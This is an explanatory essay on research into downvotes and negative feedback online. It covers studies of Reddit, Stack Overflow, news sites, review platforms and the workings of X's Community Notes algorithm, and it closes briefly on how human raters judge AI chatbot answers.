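Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, analysed Community Notes after the pilot. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025), the ratio of Republican to Democratic flags was 2.3 to 1, and the number of Republicans on the site doesn't explain the gap. The study counted a post as misleading only if users with diverse views agreed, which should remove many unfair flags.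 But this requirement can't add flags that nobody wrote, so part of the gap could still reflect which posts people chose to check, and the real difference could be smaller or larger.

Requiring agreement across political lines also reduces coverage. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, along with data on political positions in 13 countries, and concluded that the system does too little about polarizing posts. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished, while about half of the notes on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle. On Birdwatch, Republicans rated only about a quarter of Democrats' notes helpful, so it isn't surprising that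 correct notes on divisive subjects often lack support from both sides.

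## Do downvotes improve what people post?

Authors see the votes on their posts and may react to them. Operant conditioning, a theory from behavioural psychology, holds that the consequences of past behaviour guide what people or animals do next. It predicts that downvoted forum authors will write better or write less, and that upvoted authors will write more. Researchers have found conflicting results, partly because they measured different things and compared downvoted authors with different groups.

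### Matched commenters on four news sites

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) tested the prediction on about 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013. The data came from CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment.

A comment counted as negatively evaluated if it had at least ten votes and its share of upvotes was in the lowest quarter for its site. On CNN, that meant 73% upvotes or less. On Breitbart, where nearly all votes were positive, the cut-off was 96%, so an author whose comment received 19 upvotes and one downvote could count as punished.

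Downvoted authors tended to write worse comments to begin with, so simply comparing them with upvoted authors would be unfair. Cheng and colleagues first trained a statistical model on half of the comments to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone. They used this prediction as a measure of text quality because it did not depend on who wrote the comment.

They then paired authors whose comments had nearly the same predicted score, but where readers had received one comment well and the other badly. They also matched the authors on comment length, number of earlier comments and the share of upvotes those earlier comments had received, and then compared the predicted scores of each author's next three comments. CNN alone supplied 35,640 pairs. On average, the model predicted 82.8% upvotes for each comment in a pair, and each author had written about 600 earlier comments.

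On all four sites, authors wrote worse after being downvoted, though the decline was fairly small. Upvoted authors showed no consistent change. Readers also became much harsher towards downvoted authors than the wording of their comments seemed to justify. On CNN, the share of upvotes on these authors' later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points below the model's prediction.

Downvoted authors posted about 30% more often than before, upvoted authors 20% more often, and authors who got no feedback 15% less often. Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that positive feedback does not encourage authors to write more, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% increase. Downvoted authors also cast more downvotes on others in the following week, much like the restaurant reviewers who received unhelpful votes and then gave them to others. Upvoted authors did not significantly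 change how they voted.

### Did the downvotes cause the decline?

The argument depends on the text model, which was weak. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.22 with the real share of upvotes, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. It did better on 171 comments that paid workers had labelled as good or bad without knowing the author, where it explained 25% of the variation in their judgments, about twice as much as the real votes did. Even so, the matching left out most of what people regard as quality.

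A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *link how community feedback shapes user behavior*, explained how these errors could produce the same result even if downvotes had no effect. Bad comments often come in bursts during a quarrel. Suppose somebody starts one with a sarcastic comment. Other readers downvote it, but the model doesn't detect the sarcasm and predicts 83% upvotes. The author's next three comments contain open insults, which the model does detect, so its prediction falls to 70%. If this happened to 20 of every 100 downvoted authors and the rest did not change, the average would fall by 2.6 percentage points. People in a quarrel also reply quickly, which could explain the higher posting frequency.

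Cheng and colleagues considered whether quarrels could explain their result. They found that text quality fell by a similar amount when the author moved to a different thread, and that mostly different people voted on each of an author's comments, so a single quarrel is unlikely to explain the whole result. But someone who is furious about an election might write badly in several threads for a week, whatever votes they receive.

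The matching may also have contributed to the decline. Before matching, the model predicted an average of 81.0% upvotes for downvoted comments on CNN and 88.5% for upvoted ones. Pairs with a predicted 82.8% therefore tended to combine a downvoted comment slightly better than usual with an upvoted one worse than usual. Some downvoted authors would probably have returned to a lower level anyway. By the same logic, upvoted authors should have improved, but they didn't clearly do so, which suggests that the matching was not the main cause.

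Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that any vote is attention, so even a downvote can be rewarding. That would fit the finding that authors began posting less often only when nobody voted on their comments.

### From 101 to 99 on Reddit

For *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* (*Journal of Marketing Research*, 2026), Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 communities, according to Dolan.

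People with controversial opinions may attract more downvotes and also post more, so the researchers had to separate the effect of downvotes from differences between the people who receive them. They used karma, a public score that rises with a user's upvotes and falls with their downvotes. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a user whose karma falls from 101 to 99 is more likely to notice than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100, although both lose two points. If the two users are otherwise alike, any difference in what they do next should come from noticing the loss.

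Users who lost a noticeable amount of karma were more likely to post again. Fong explains that they tended to post more until their karma had recovered. They also kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them, while trying some new ones, so the researchers found no sign that they were retreating into groups where everybody agrees.

This method isolates cause and effect more convincingly than matching by a weak text model, but the evidence is mainly about people near a round number. Somebody who has just fallen to 99 needs only one point to get back to 100, while a person who falls from 5,460 to 5,400 has no such easy target and may react differently.

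The method also probably gives more weight to people with little karma. For scores between 100 and 999, a two-point loss changes the first digit of 2 in every 100 scores. For scores between 10,000 and 99,999, it changes the first digit of only 2 in every 10,000. Active users may lose more than two points at a time, which would reduce the imbalance.

The researchers measured tone with Google software that scores how strongly a text expresses feelings about a topic. According to the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, which describes an earlier version of the study, they compared comments whose score fell from positive to negative with the same user's other comments whose score fell without changing sign. After an intense comment dropped below zero, its author wrote more mildly about the topic the next time. Upvotes had no equivalent moderating effect.

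The result covers only people who returned to the topic, so it leaves out anyone too annoyed or discouraged to mention it again. The researchers also left open whether people would soften their tone on politics, religion or sport. A milder tone can make an insult less harmful, but it doesn't correct a false claim. Someone who falsely claims that a medicine is safe for babies may even be more persuasive once they stop shouting and say it calmly.

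Both studies found that downvoted people posted more. Their findings on quality are harder to compare, because Cheng and colleagues predicted votes from wording while the Reddit study measured emotional intensity. The Reddit study's abstract, which Lewis (2026) reproduces in *Selling Advice*, interprets the results as users trying to maintain their reputation, and Fong expects similar behaviour on other sites where users have reputations.

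### Who stops asking on Stack Overflow

Programmers on Stack Overflow reacted differently. The site used to deduct reputation from people who downvoted questions, but it later dropped this penalty. Yang (2020) used the change as a natural experiment in *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation*. The change removed a deterrent to downvoting for reasons unrelated to any particular asker, so some people presumably got downvotes that they would have escaped under the old rule.

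Yang found that downvotes made people less likely to ask or answer again. Those who returned wrote longer posts than would have been expected without a downvote. Yang takes the extra length as a sign of effort and concludes that downvotes improve quality but reduce quantity.

Length is a rough measure of quality, since a long question can still omit the error message that readers need. Average length can also rise because some people leave, even if those who stay write no differently. Suppose five askers usually write 100 words and five write 200, for an average of 150. If downvotes drive away three of the short writers, the average rises to about 171 words, although nobody has written a longer question. Yang's analysis may account for some of this, but a simple comparison of average quality before and after would not.

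Shankar (2022) studied regular contributors to Stack Overflow, using about 1.2 million data points. These contributors posted fewer answers after downvotes, but also after upvotes. The reaction to downvotes was about twice as strong, and the difference was largest among users with high reputations. Some of the decline may occur because people often receive votes after a busy spell of answering and then take a break. The difference between the two reactions is therefore more informative than the decline after either kind of vote.

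Downvotes made people post more on Reddit and less on Stack Overflow, possibly because a Reddit user can try to regain karma with a quick joke in any community, while a programmer needs another question or answer that meets Stack Overflow's standards. The studies also followed different people over different periods, so they can't show why the effects differed.

### What happens when a site removes downvotes

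Reviewers on a restaurant site reacted more like the Reddit users. In *Negative peer feedback and user content generation*, Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2025) found that reviewers who received negative votes were more likely to stay than those who received no feedback. Among reviewers who wrote again, negative feedback also led to more frequent and better reviews. In an earlier version, *Any Feedback is Welcome* (2021), they warned that simply removing the downvote button did not seem to be the best solution, because getting no feedback was worse.

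Shen, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Penalty or Reward?*, reached a similar conclusion about Amazon. They built a statistical model of how reviewers' motivation changed over time, and found that negative votes and lost reputation led people to write more often and put more effort into their reviews. They then used the model to simulate a site without these penalties. The simulation in *Penalty or Reward?* predicted these reductions:

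| Simulated change | Likelihood of writing a review, short term | Likelihood, long term | Effort, short term | Effort, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative votes | −7.85% | −2.39% | −14.82% | −4.50% |
| No loss of reputation | −2.82% | −1.40% | −7.52% | −3.45% |

*Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied a restaurant review platform that actually disabled downvotes. It used regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden change in reviewing at the moment of the redesign. People wrote fewer reviews, as the Amazon simulation would predict, but the reviews got better. If another event, such as a marketing campaign or a public holiday, happens at the same time, this method can attribute its effect to the redesign.

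Numbers fell more among long-standing reviewers, and several of the improvements in quality came mainly from people with few followers. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai suggest that some reviewers found the change unfair, while others who stayed wanted to stand out. Perhaps long-standing reviewers resented that careless reviews were no longer penalized, and newcomers saw a better chance of getting noticed.

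This doesn't necessarily contradict the research by Zhu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the later study, because the two studies compare different things. Zhu and colleagues examined how a reviewer responds to a negative vote compared with no feedback. The later study examined what happens when nobody can cast or receive a negative vote, which also affects people who have never had one.

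That could be most people. Unhelpful votes were rare on the Asian restaurant site. If downvotes were equally rare on the platform that removed them, being downvoted can't explain much of the overall change. The possibility of a downvote, or what the button implied about the site, would have to explain the rest.

People may also dismiss a downvote without learning from it. In an experiment reported in *Nonverbal Peer Feedback and User Contribution in Online Forums* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people who got positive feedback credited their own ability and the fairness of the raters about equally. Those who got negative feedback were more inclined to blame unfair raters. Someone who thinks the raters are unfair has little reason to look for a mistake in the post.

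### Upvotes do more than the news sites suggested

Randomised experiments have since challenged the conclusion that praise changes little. In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) studied 12,182 people who had answered questions on Stack Overflow and gave some of them a single anonymous upvote. The upvote made them about 15% more likely to write another answer within three weeks, and the difference in participation lasted at least four months. The quality of their answers stayed about the same.

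The upvote also made recipients more likely to vote on other people's posts. Their chance of casting at least one upvote rose by about 7%, and their chance of casting at least one downvote rose by about 20%, although the total number of downvotes rose by only 2.1%. Users can therefore start downvoting without having been downvoted themselves. Some recipients may have started because the extra points gave them the minimum reputation required to downvote.

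*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with people who had asked questions. Some of the 22,856 questions in the final sample received one or two anonymous upvotes.

| Within four weeks | No experimental upvote | One or two upvotes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

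A second upvote had no further effect. The effect on asking was no longer significant after twelve weeks, but the effect on answering persisted. Wachs and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the effect on answering to visibility. An upvote moves a question up the site's ranking, which makes an answer more likely, and people who have received help seem more willing to help others. The same mechanism could make downvotes more discouraging, because a downvoted question may go unanswered, leaving its author with neither approval nor help.

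These two experiments show that upvotes increase participation, but not that they improve quality. *When Recognition Outweighs Popularity* (White, 2025) reports an experiment that found both effects. Researchers randomly gave 1,696 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, either extra upvotes or extra followers. Those given extra upvotes wrote more, longer and better answers for over three months, while extra followers had no comparable benefit. The researchers used a language model to grade nearly 13,000 answers.

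None of the three experiments gave anyone a downvote. The researchers who did cast random downvotes, on Reddit and the unnamed news site, tracked the posts' scores, not what the posters wrote next. The evidence that upvotes encourage people is therefore stronger than the evidence about how downvotes affect them, and comparing the figures is not a safe way to judge which has the larger effect.

### People who never post

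Research on downvoted authors also leaves out people who keep quiet because they expect downvotes. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, suggests that the risk of downvotes strongly affects whether people take part in a community that disagrees with them. Downvotes reduce a user's site-wide karma, so someone who enters a hostile discussion can lose reputation they earned elsewhere.

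Suppose 100 people consider posting an unpopular view, 60 stay silent because they fear downvotes, and the other 40 all get downvoted. If the 40 then post more often, researchers who study only downvoted users will conclude that downvotes encourage participation, because they will miss the 60 who never posted. The finding that downvoted Reddit users stay in the same community is therefore compatible with fear of downvotes keeping most dissenters there from posting.

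### Better for whom, and compared with what?

The next table lists the main results on downvotes. The comparison group matters because downvoted authors can do worse than upvoted authors but still better than authors who were ignored. A dash means the result concerns other outcomes.

| Study | Comparison | Quantity | Quality | Tone | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, news comments | Upvoted authors of similar comments | More | Worse | – | More likely |
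| Deolankar and colleagues, Reddit | Less noticeable losses | More | – | Milder after an intense comment | No retreat from the community |
| Yang, Stack Overflow questions | No downvotes | Less | Longer posts | – | Less likely |
| Zhu and colleagues, restaurant reviews | No feedback | More | Better | – | More likely |
| Shen and colleagues, Amazon reviews | Simulated site without negative votes | More | More effort | – | – |
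| Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, restaurant reviews | Same site after it removed downvotes | More | Worse | – | – |

Most of these studies link downvotes to more posting, with Stack Overflow as the main exception. A review site that needs more reviews might count this as a success, but a forum with an abusive user should not. If that user writes 10 comments a week and 4 are abusive, a 30% increase brings the total to 13. The abusive share would have to fall from 40% to below about 31% before other people saw fewer abusive comments.

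Losing users can also be good or bad for a site. The site may lose years of good answers if a newcomer leaves after one badly worded question, but readers benefit if the person who leaves has repeatedly posted dangerous code. The fall in numbers Yang found would be easier to judge with a breakdown of who left.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad behaviour might work better than downvoting it, because people who got no feedback posted less. But silence could also drive away good contributors, as the restaurant research by Zhu and colleagues suggests, and other readers would lose the warning that downvotes give them.

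## How Community Notes counts negative judgments

Contributors to Community Notes on X warn readers about a misleading post by writing a short note instead of downvoting the post. Other contributors then rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". The note is a negative judgment of the post, and a "Not Helpful" rating is a negative judgment of the note, so it in effect defends the post.

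A Community Note on X stays hidden from ordinary users until people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. But a like adds to a post's total immediately, even if everyone who likes the post supports the same party.

Twitter's pilot used a less demanding rule. It showed the notes with the most helpful ratings, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), and participants often rated notes along party lines. In March 2022 the company switched to bridging, which counts a judgment only if people who usually disagree share it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents that the company announced the change publicly and in a banner inside the rating page. Raters therefore had a chance to learn that their votes would count differently.

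### A score for agreement across viewpoints

The algorithm turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the numbers that best fit this equation, which Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful whatever they contain. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which the algorithm infers from past ratings without using anyone's party affiliation. If a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the last term is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. X shows notes that score at least 0.40, labels those below −0.05 "Not Helpful", and keeps those in between hidden under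 the label "Needs More Ratings".

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. The +1 side rates a note 1, and the −1 side rates it 0. The first rating gives 1 = 0.2 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint, and the second gives 0 = 0.2 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint. Adding the equations gives 1 = 0.4 + 2 × helpfulness, so the note's helpfulness is 0.3 and the note stays hidden.

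| Average rating from one side | Average rating from the other | Helpfulness | Result under the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Shown |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Shown |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Hidden |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Hidden and labelled "Not Helpful" |

The note in the first row would score 0.3 even if 90 raters came from the side that liked it and only 10 from the side that didn't. A simple vote count would give it 90% approval. One side can therefore keep a note off the site, but it can't get the note labelled "Not Helpful" if the other side likes it. That label counts against the note's author and everyone who rated the note helpful.

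The model also gives more weight to "Not Helpful" ratings from people who rarely give them. If a generous rater with a leniency of 0.3 marks a politically neutral note "Not Helpful", the rating pulls the note's helpfulness towards 0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. The same rating from a habitual critic with a leniency of −0.2 pulls it only towards 0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

These examples leave out regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty on helpfulness and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoints. When either helpfulness or viewpoint could explain a pattern of ratings, the algorithm therefore favours viewpoint, so real scores tend to be lower than those in the table. An overall mean of 0.2 is realistic, though, since Truong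 and colleagues got 0.17 when they ran the algorithm on X's full data.

X has added further conditions over the years. A note's viewpoint must be within 0.5 of zero, so X hides a very one-sided note even if it scores above 0.40. If raters tag a note "Incorrect" when their past ratings suggest they wouldn't, X raises the score the note needs or blocks it.

Since early 2025, Community Notes (2025) has also labelled a note "Not Helpful" if at least three people on each side have rated it, each side's average rating is 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. The note in the fourth row of the table would now get this label, although its score of 0.1 is well above −0.05. This rule makes it easier to penalize a note that both sides mostly reject. The 0.40 threshold still applied to notes written up to June 2026.

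Community Notes raters seem willing to criticize. Of the about 133 million ratings in the data that Truong and colleagues used, 59.6% were "Helpful", 37.4% were "Not Helpful" and 3.0% were "Somewhat Helpful". Negative votes were far rarer on the restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied. People volunteer for Community Notes to judge, and they may rate a note "Not Helpful" to defend a post they agree with.

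### Few notes appear, and many appear late

In the first four years of Community Notes, X showed only 8.3% of the notes that people wrote. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% stayed at "Needs More Ratings", and that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one shown. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), later updated to cover notes up to June 2026, reports that the share of notes shown has broadly declined since May 2024. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) gives a share similar to the earlier 8.3% for recent notes by people, and about twice that for notes by AI systems.

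| Notes written | Shown | Needs more ratings | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 8.3% | 87.7% | 4.0% |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | 9.4% | 87.1% | 3.5% |
| September 2025 to March 2026, by people only | 8.9% | – | – |

These figures don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many misleading posts never got a note. Some hidden notes deserve to stay hidden, and in others the writer argues that the post needs no note. But the system clearly misses a lot. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear.

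Writing more notes on a post doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on one, either. In August 2023, Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with the words "Election Interference". The post attracted 90 notes, more than any other in the data Mohammadi and colleagues studied, but none reached "Helpful" status. The researchers suggest that competing notes on the same post may divide raters' attention.

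Raters can also disagree along more than one dimension, but X's model has only one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reconstructed the model and found a second dimension that predicted ratings even on topics left out of the calculation. Hidden notes that divided raters along this dimension would have stayed hidden even with it added to the model, because their helpfulness scores remained just as low. Some of these notes may simply have been less helpful. In small languages, there may also be too few raters on each side to produce any agreement.

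Notes that do appear take an average of 26 hours, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. The average probably includes some very slow notes, and ISD found a median lag of just over 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. X holds back every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose its "Helpful" status. Even three hours is only about 12% of the 26-hour average, so most of the delay comes from waiting for people to write and rate notes.

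Individual users notice falsehoods much sooner than notes appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of over 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours to appear. Somebody had usually spotted the problem on the first day, but the system had not yet produced a warning that every reader would see.

A late note does much less good because most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them come before the note appears. If the note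 halves the rest, it prevents 100 reposts, or 10% of the total.

### Errors when every rater is honest

Researchers can't easily tell how many hidden notes X should have shown, because there is no agreed measure of a note's true helpfulness. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters whose true characteristics they had chosen. They then ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones. The simulated raters fit the algorithm's assumptions, which should have made correct decisions easier.

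The study reports four error rates, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 notes deserve to appear, and that the algorithm shows 200 notes, of which 150 deserve it and 50 don't. The third column of the table gives the four rates for this example. The fourth column gives them for a simulation in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the last column gives them for realistic numbers of ratings.

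| Error rate | Meaning | Invented example | Everyone rates everything | Realistic number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay hidden | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.3% | Mostly above 40% |
| Pollution | Share of shown notes that are unhelpful | 50 of 200 (25%) | 7.0% | Up to almost 80% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that appear | 50 of 700 (7%) | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
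| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are helpful | 150 of 800 (19%) | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

The algorithm worked very well when each note had 2,000 ratings. In the realistic simulations, where notes averaged about 92 ratings, it hid a large share of the helpful ones. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the smaller number of ratings probably explains much of the gap. When raters varied widely in leniency, the algorithm hid more than 80% of helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarized, most of those it showed were unhelpful. Errors fell when people mostly rated notes from the other side, although the algorithm still hid a large share of helpful notes.

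The pollution figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. The simulations count a note with a true score of 0.39 as unhelpful, along with any note that scores well but leans too far to one side. Without polarization or bias, the notes the algorithm showed were on average only about 1% less helpful than those it should have shown, so many of the wrongly shown notes must have been near misses.

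The simulated algorithm also displayed around 20% of notes in the mildest conditions, more than twice the share shown on X. One reason may be that Truong and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings. The exact error rates may not apply to X, but the simulations show that honest raters alone don't prevent large losses. They also suggest that a fairly small minority of dishonest raters could keep accurate notes hidden.

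### Penalties for raters who disagree

X judges its raters as well as their notes. It compares each rating with the note's final status and has no equivalent of Slashdot's metamoderators. Since September 2022, a contributor's "Rating Impact" score has risen when a rating matches that status and fallen when it doesn't. New contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. Writers lose that right if at least three of their five latest notes are labelled "Not Helpful". The algorithm also discards all ratings from people whose ratings match the final status less than two-thirds of the time.

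These rules should weed out careless and hostile raters, but they can also penalize someone for making a correct judgment too early or when other raters disagree. This tempts raters to match the outcome they expect. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater's report as a mixture of the rater's own opinion and that expected outcome, which gets more weight on controversial notes.

Suppose a rater privately thinks a note deserves 0.9 but expects the final verdict to be 0.1. On an uncontroversial topic, the rater might weight their own opinion at 75% and report 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. On a controversial topic, they might weight it at only 25% and report 0.3. The algorithm would record this supporter of the note as closer to an opponent, and the consensus would look stronger than it was.

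Raters' behaviour on X changed in the way this model predicts. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% before October 2022 to 36.2% afterwards. Those who remained were closer to the centre on average, though the uncertainty around that shift is large. Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods. The correlation between their ratings and the model's measure of how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

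Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. Approval then rose generally, but less for notes on controversial topics. The share of posts whose first note was eventually judged helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others.

It is hard to attribute all of this to the penalties because other changes happened at around the same time. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note, which helps explain why both shares rose. Elon Musk also took over the company that October, and it then opened the programme to many more people. Following the same 1,202 raters keeps newcomers out of the group being studied, but newcomers could still affect which notes that group could rate.

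The correlation between viewpoint and ratings could also weaken because the penalties led people to read their opponents' notes more carefully instead of rejecting them automatically, which would be an improvement. Bertani and colleagues see reduced polarization as an effect of bridging itself. To distinguish conformity from fairness, we would need to know whether the minority's earlier ratings were right, but the data contain only the ratings people gave.

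Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. Their method first fits the usual equation and measures how far each rating is from the prediction. It then fits the equation again, dividing each rater's weight by the variance (the average squared size) of their errors. If one rater's ratings usually miss the prediction by 0.1 and another's by 0.4, the variances are 0.01 and 0.16, so the first rater counts 16 times as much. A rater who consistently dissents keeps their influence because the equation already accounts for their viewpoint.

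On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings better than X's did, with an average error 5.7% smaller and a median error 28% smaller. But predicting ratings tests reliability more than validity. Someone who marks every note "Helpful" is easy to predict, but their ratings give no information about the quality of any particular note, so a working version would need some way to stop such raters from gaining influence.

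### Whose complaints should count for more?

The problem of deciding which raters to trust is older than Community Notes. Sites that trust some critics more than others often choose whom to trust based on other critics' opinions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, studied a simple version in which people complain about one another directly and the site ranks everyone by reliability.

Complaints affect rankings differently from praise here. Suppose Ann complains about Ben, and Ben complains about Cat. Ann ranks first because nobody has complained about her. Ben ranks last because his critic is the most reliable person in the group, and Cat ranks second because her critic is Ben. If both messages were praise, Cat would rank first, Ben second and Ann last.

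Tennenholtz considered three requirements that a ranking based on complaints should meet:

- **Generality:** the site can produce a ranking for any pattern of complaints.
- **Transitivity:** if one person's critics are more reliable than another's, or match them and include an extra critic, that person ranks lower.
- **Weak monotonicity:** if transitivity doesn't settle who ranks lower, the lower-ranked person must have at least one critic who is more reliable than at least one of the other person's critics.

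Each sounds reasonable, but no method can satisfy all three. Tennenholtz's proof uses four people. Ann complains about Ben and Cat, Ben complains about Cat, Cat complains about Dan, and Dan complains about Ann. One way to reach the contradiction is as follows:

1. Ann has complained about both Ben and Cat, but Cat has Ben as an extra critic. Cat must rank below Ben.
2. Dan's only critic is Cat. Cat's critics include Ben, who ranks above her, and also Ann, so Cat must rank below Dan.
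3. Ann's only critic is Dan, who ranks above Dan's own critic, Cat. Ann must rank below Dan.
4. Ben's only critic is Ann, who ranks below her own critic, Dan. Ann must therefore rank below Ben.
5. If Ben ranked level with Dan or above him, Cat's critics would outweigh Ann's and Cat would rank below Ann. But then Ben's critic (Ann) would be more reliable than Dan's (Cat), which would put Ben below Dan. Ben must therefore rank below Dan after all.
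6. Under weak monotonicity, Ben can rank below Dan only if Ann ranks above Cat. The order must be Dan, Ben, Ann, Cat.

Cat now ranks below Ann, although Ann's critic (Dan) is more reliable than either of Cat's critics (Ann and Ben). This violates weak monotonicity, so no ranking is left.

Tennenholtz also proved the theorem for praise alone, and for praise and complaints together. A site can meet any two of the requirements if it gives up the third. Without weak monotonicity, for example, the order Dan, Ben, Ann, Cat is acceptable, and Cat ranks last because two people complained about her. Giving up weak monotonicity lets the number of critics outweigh their reliability, which helps anyone who can organise a crowd of complainers.

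Community Notes doesn't fit this framework exactly, because contributors rate notes and the algorithm estimates everyone's position at once. But it has the same circularity, since the verdict on a note depends on which raters count, which in turn depends on earlier verdicts. The theorem rules out a perfect general solution to the simple version of the problem, but it doesn't rule out a method that works well on most patterns that occur in practice.

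### What strict thresholds buy

Defenders of strict thresholds can point out that a wrong note also does harm. It appears beneath someone's post with the apparent backing of the community, and a few bad notes could make readers ignore the rest. On this view, it is sensible to hide many good notes in order to show very few bad ones.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals found 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. A reader who sees a note on a medical claim therefore has good reason to take it seriously, though the same might not be true of notes about a war or an election. This finding doesn't contradict the high pollution rates in some simulations, because an accurate note can still be one-sided or fall just below the threshold.

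In experiments that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or share it. Authors whose posts received notes then posted less often, though their posts showed signs of more careful thinking. Some small accounts gained followers after getting a note, so a note can also bring attention to the author.

Readers' trust in notes is harder to attribute to the thresholds. People generally prefer notes to labels that simply call a post false, but that may be because notes explain what is wrong and usually link to a source. Readers might trust a well-explained note just as much if X had published it under a looser rule. An experiment could test this by lowering the threshold for a random sample of posts, then asking readers how much they trusted the notes and independent experts how accurate the notes were.

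The value of strictness also depends on how much harm a false or misleading post can do before a note appears. A day's delay in correcting a misleading quotation from a celebrity may do little harm, but during a hurricane, a false claim about where to find shelter could send people to the wrong place within hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note.

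According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company uses the feature instead of outside fact-checkers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Truong and colleagues cite figures suggesting that Meta had published only about 6% of its notes by the summer of 2025. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that delays may make notes inadequate as the main safeguard in crises and conflicts, and that armed groups or governments could manipulate the ratings.

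## Do human raters miss faults in AI answers?

People who rate chatbot answers for an AI developer usually have no earlier votes to copy and no reason to fear retaliation. If they still penalize faults less accurately than they reward merits, copying and fear can't be the main reasons.

Whether human raters miss a fault depends largely on whether they can recognize it by reading the answer. They can recognize an insult or a recipe for poison this way, but they have to check facts or wait to find a plausible error, flattery, or advice that does damage months later.

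### Do raters agree about open harm?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, collected judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers, or tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

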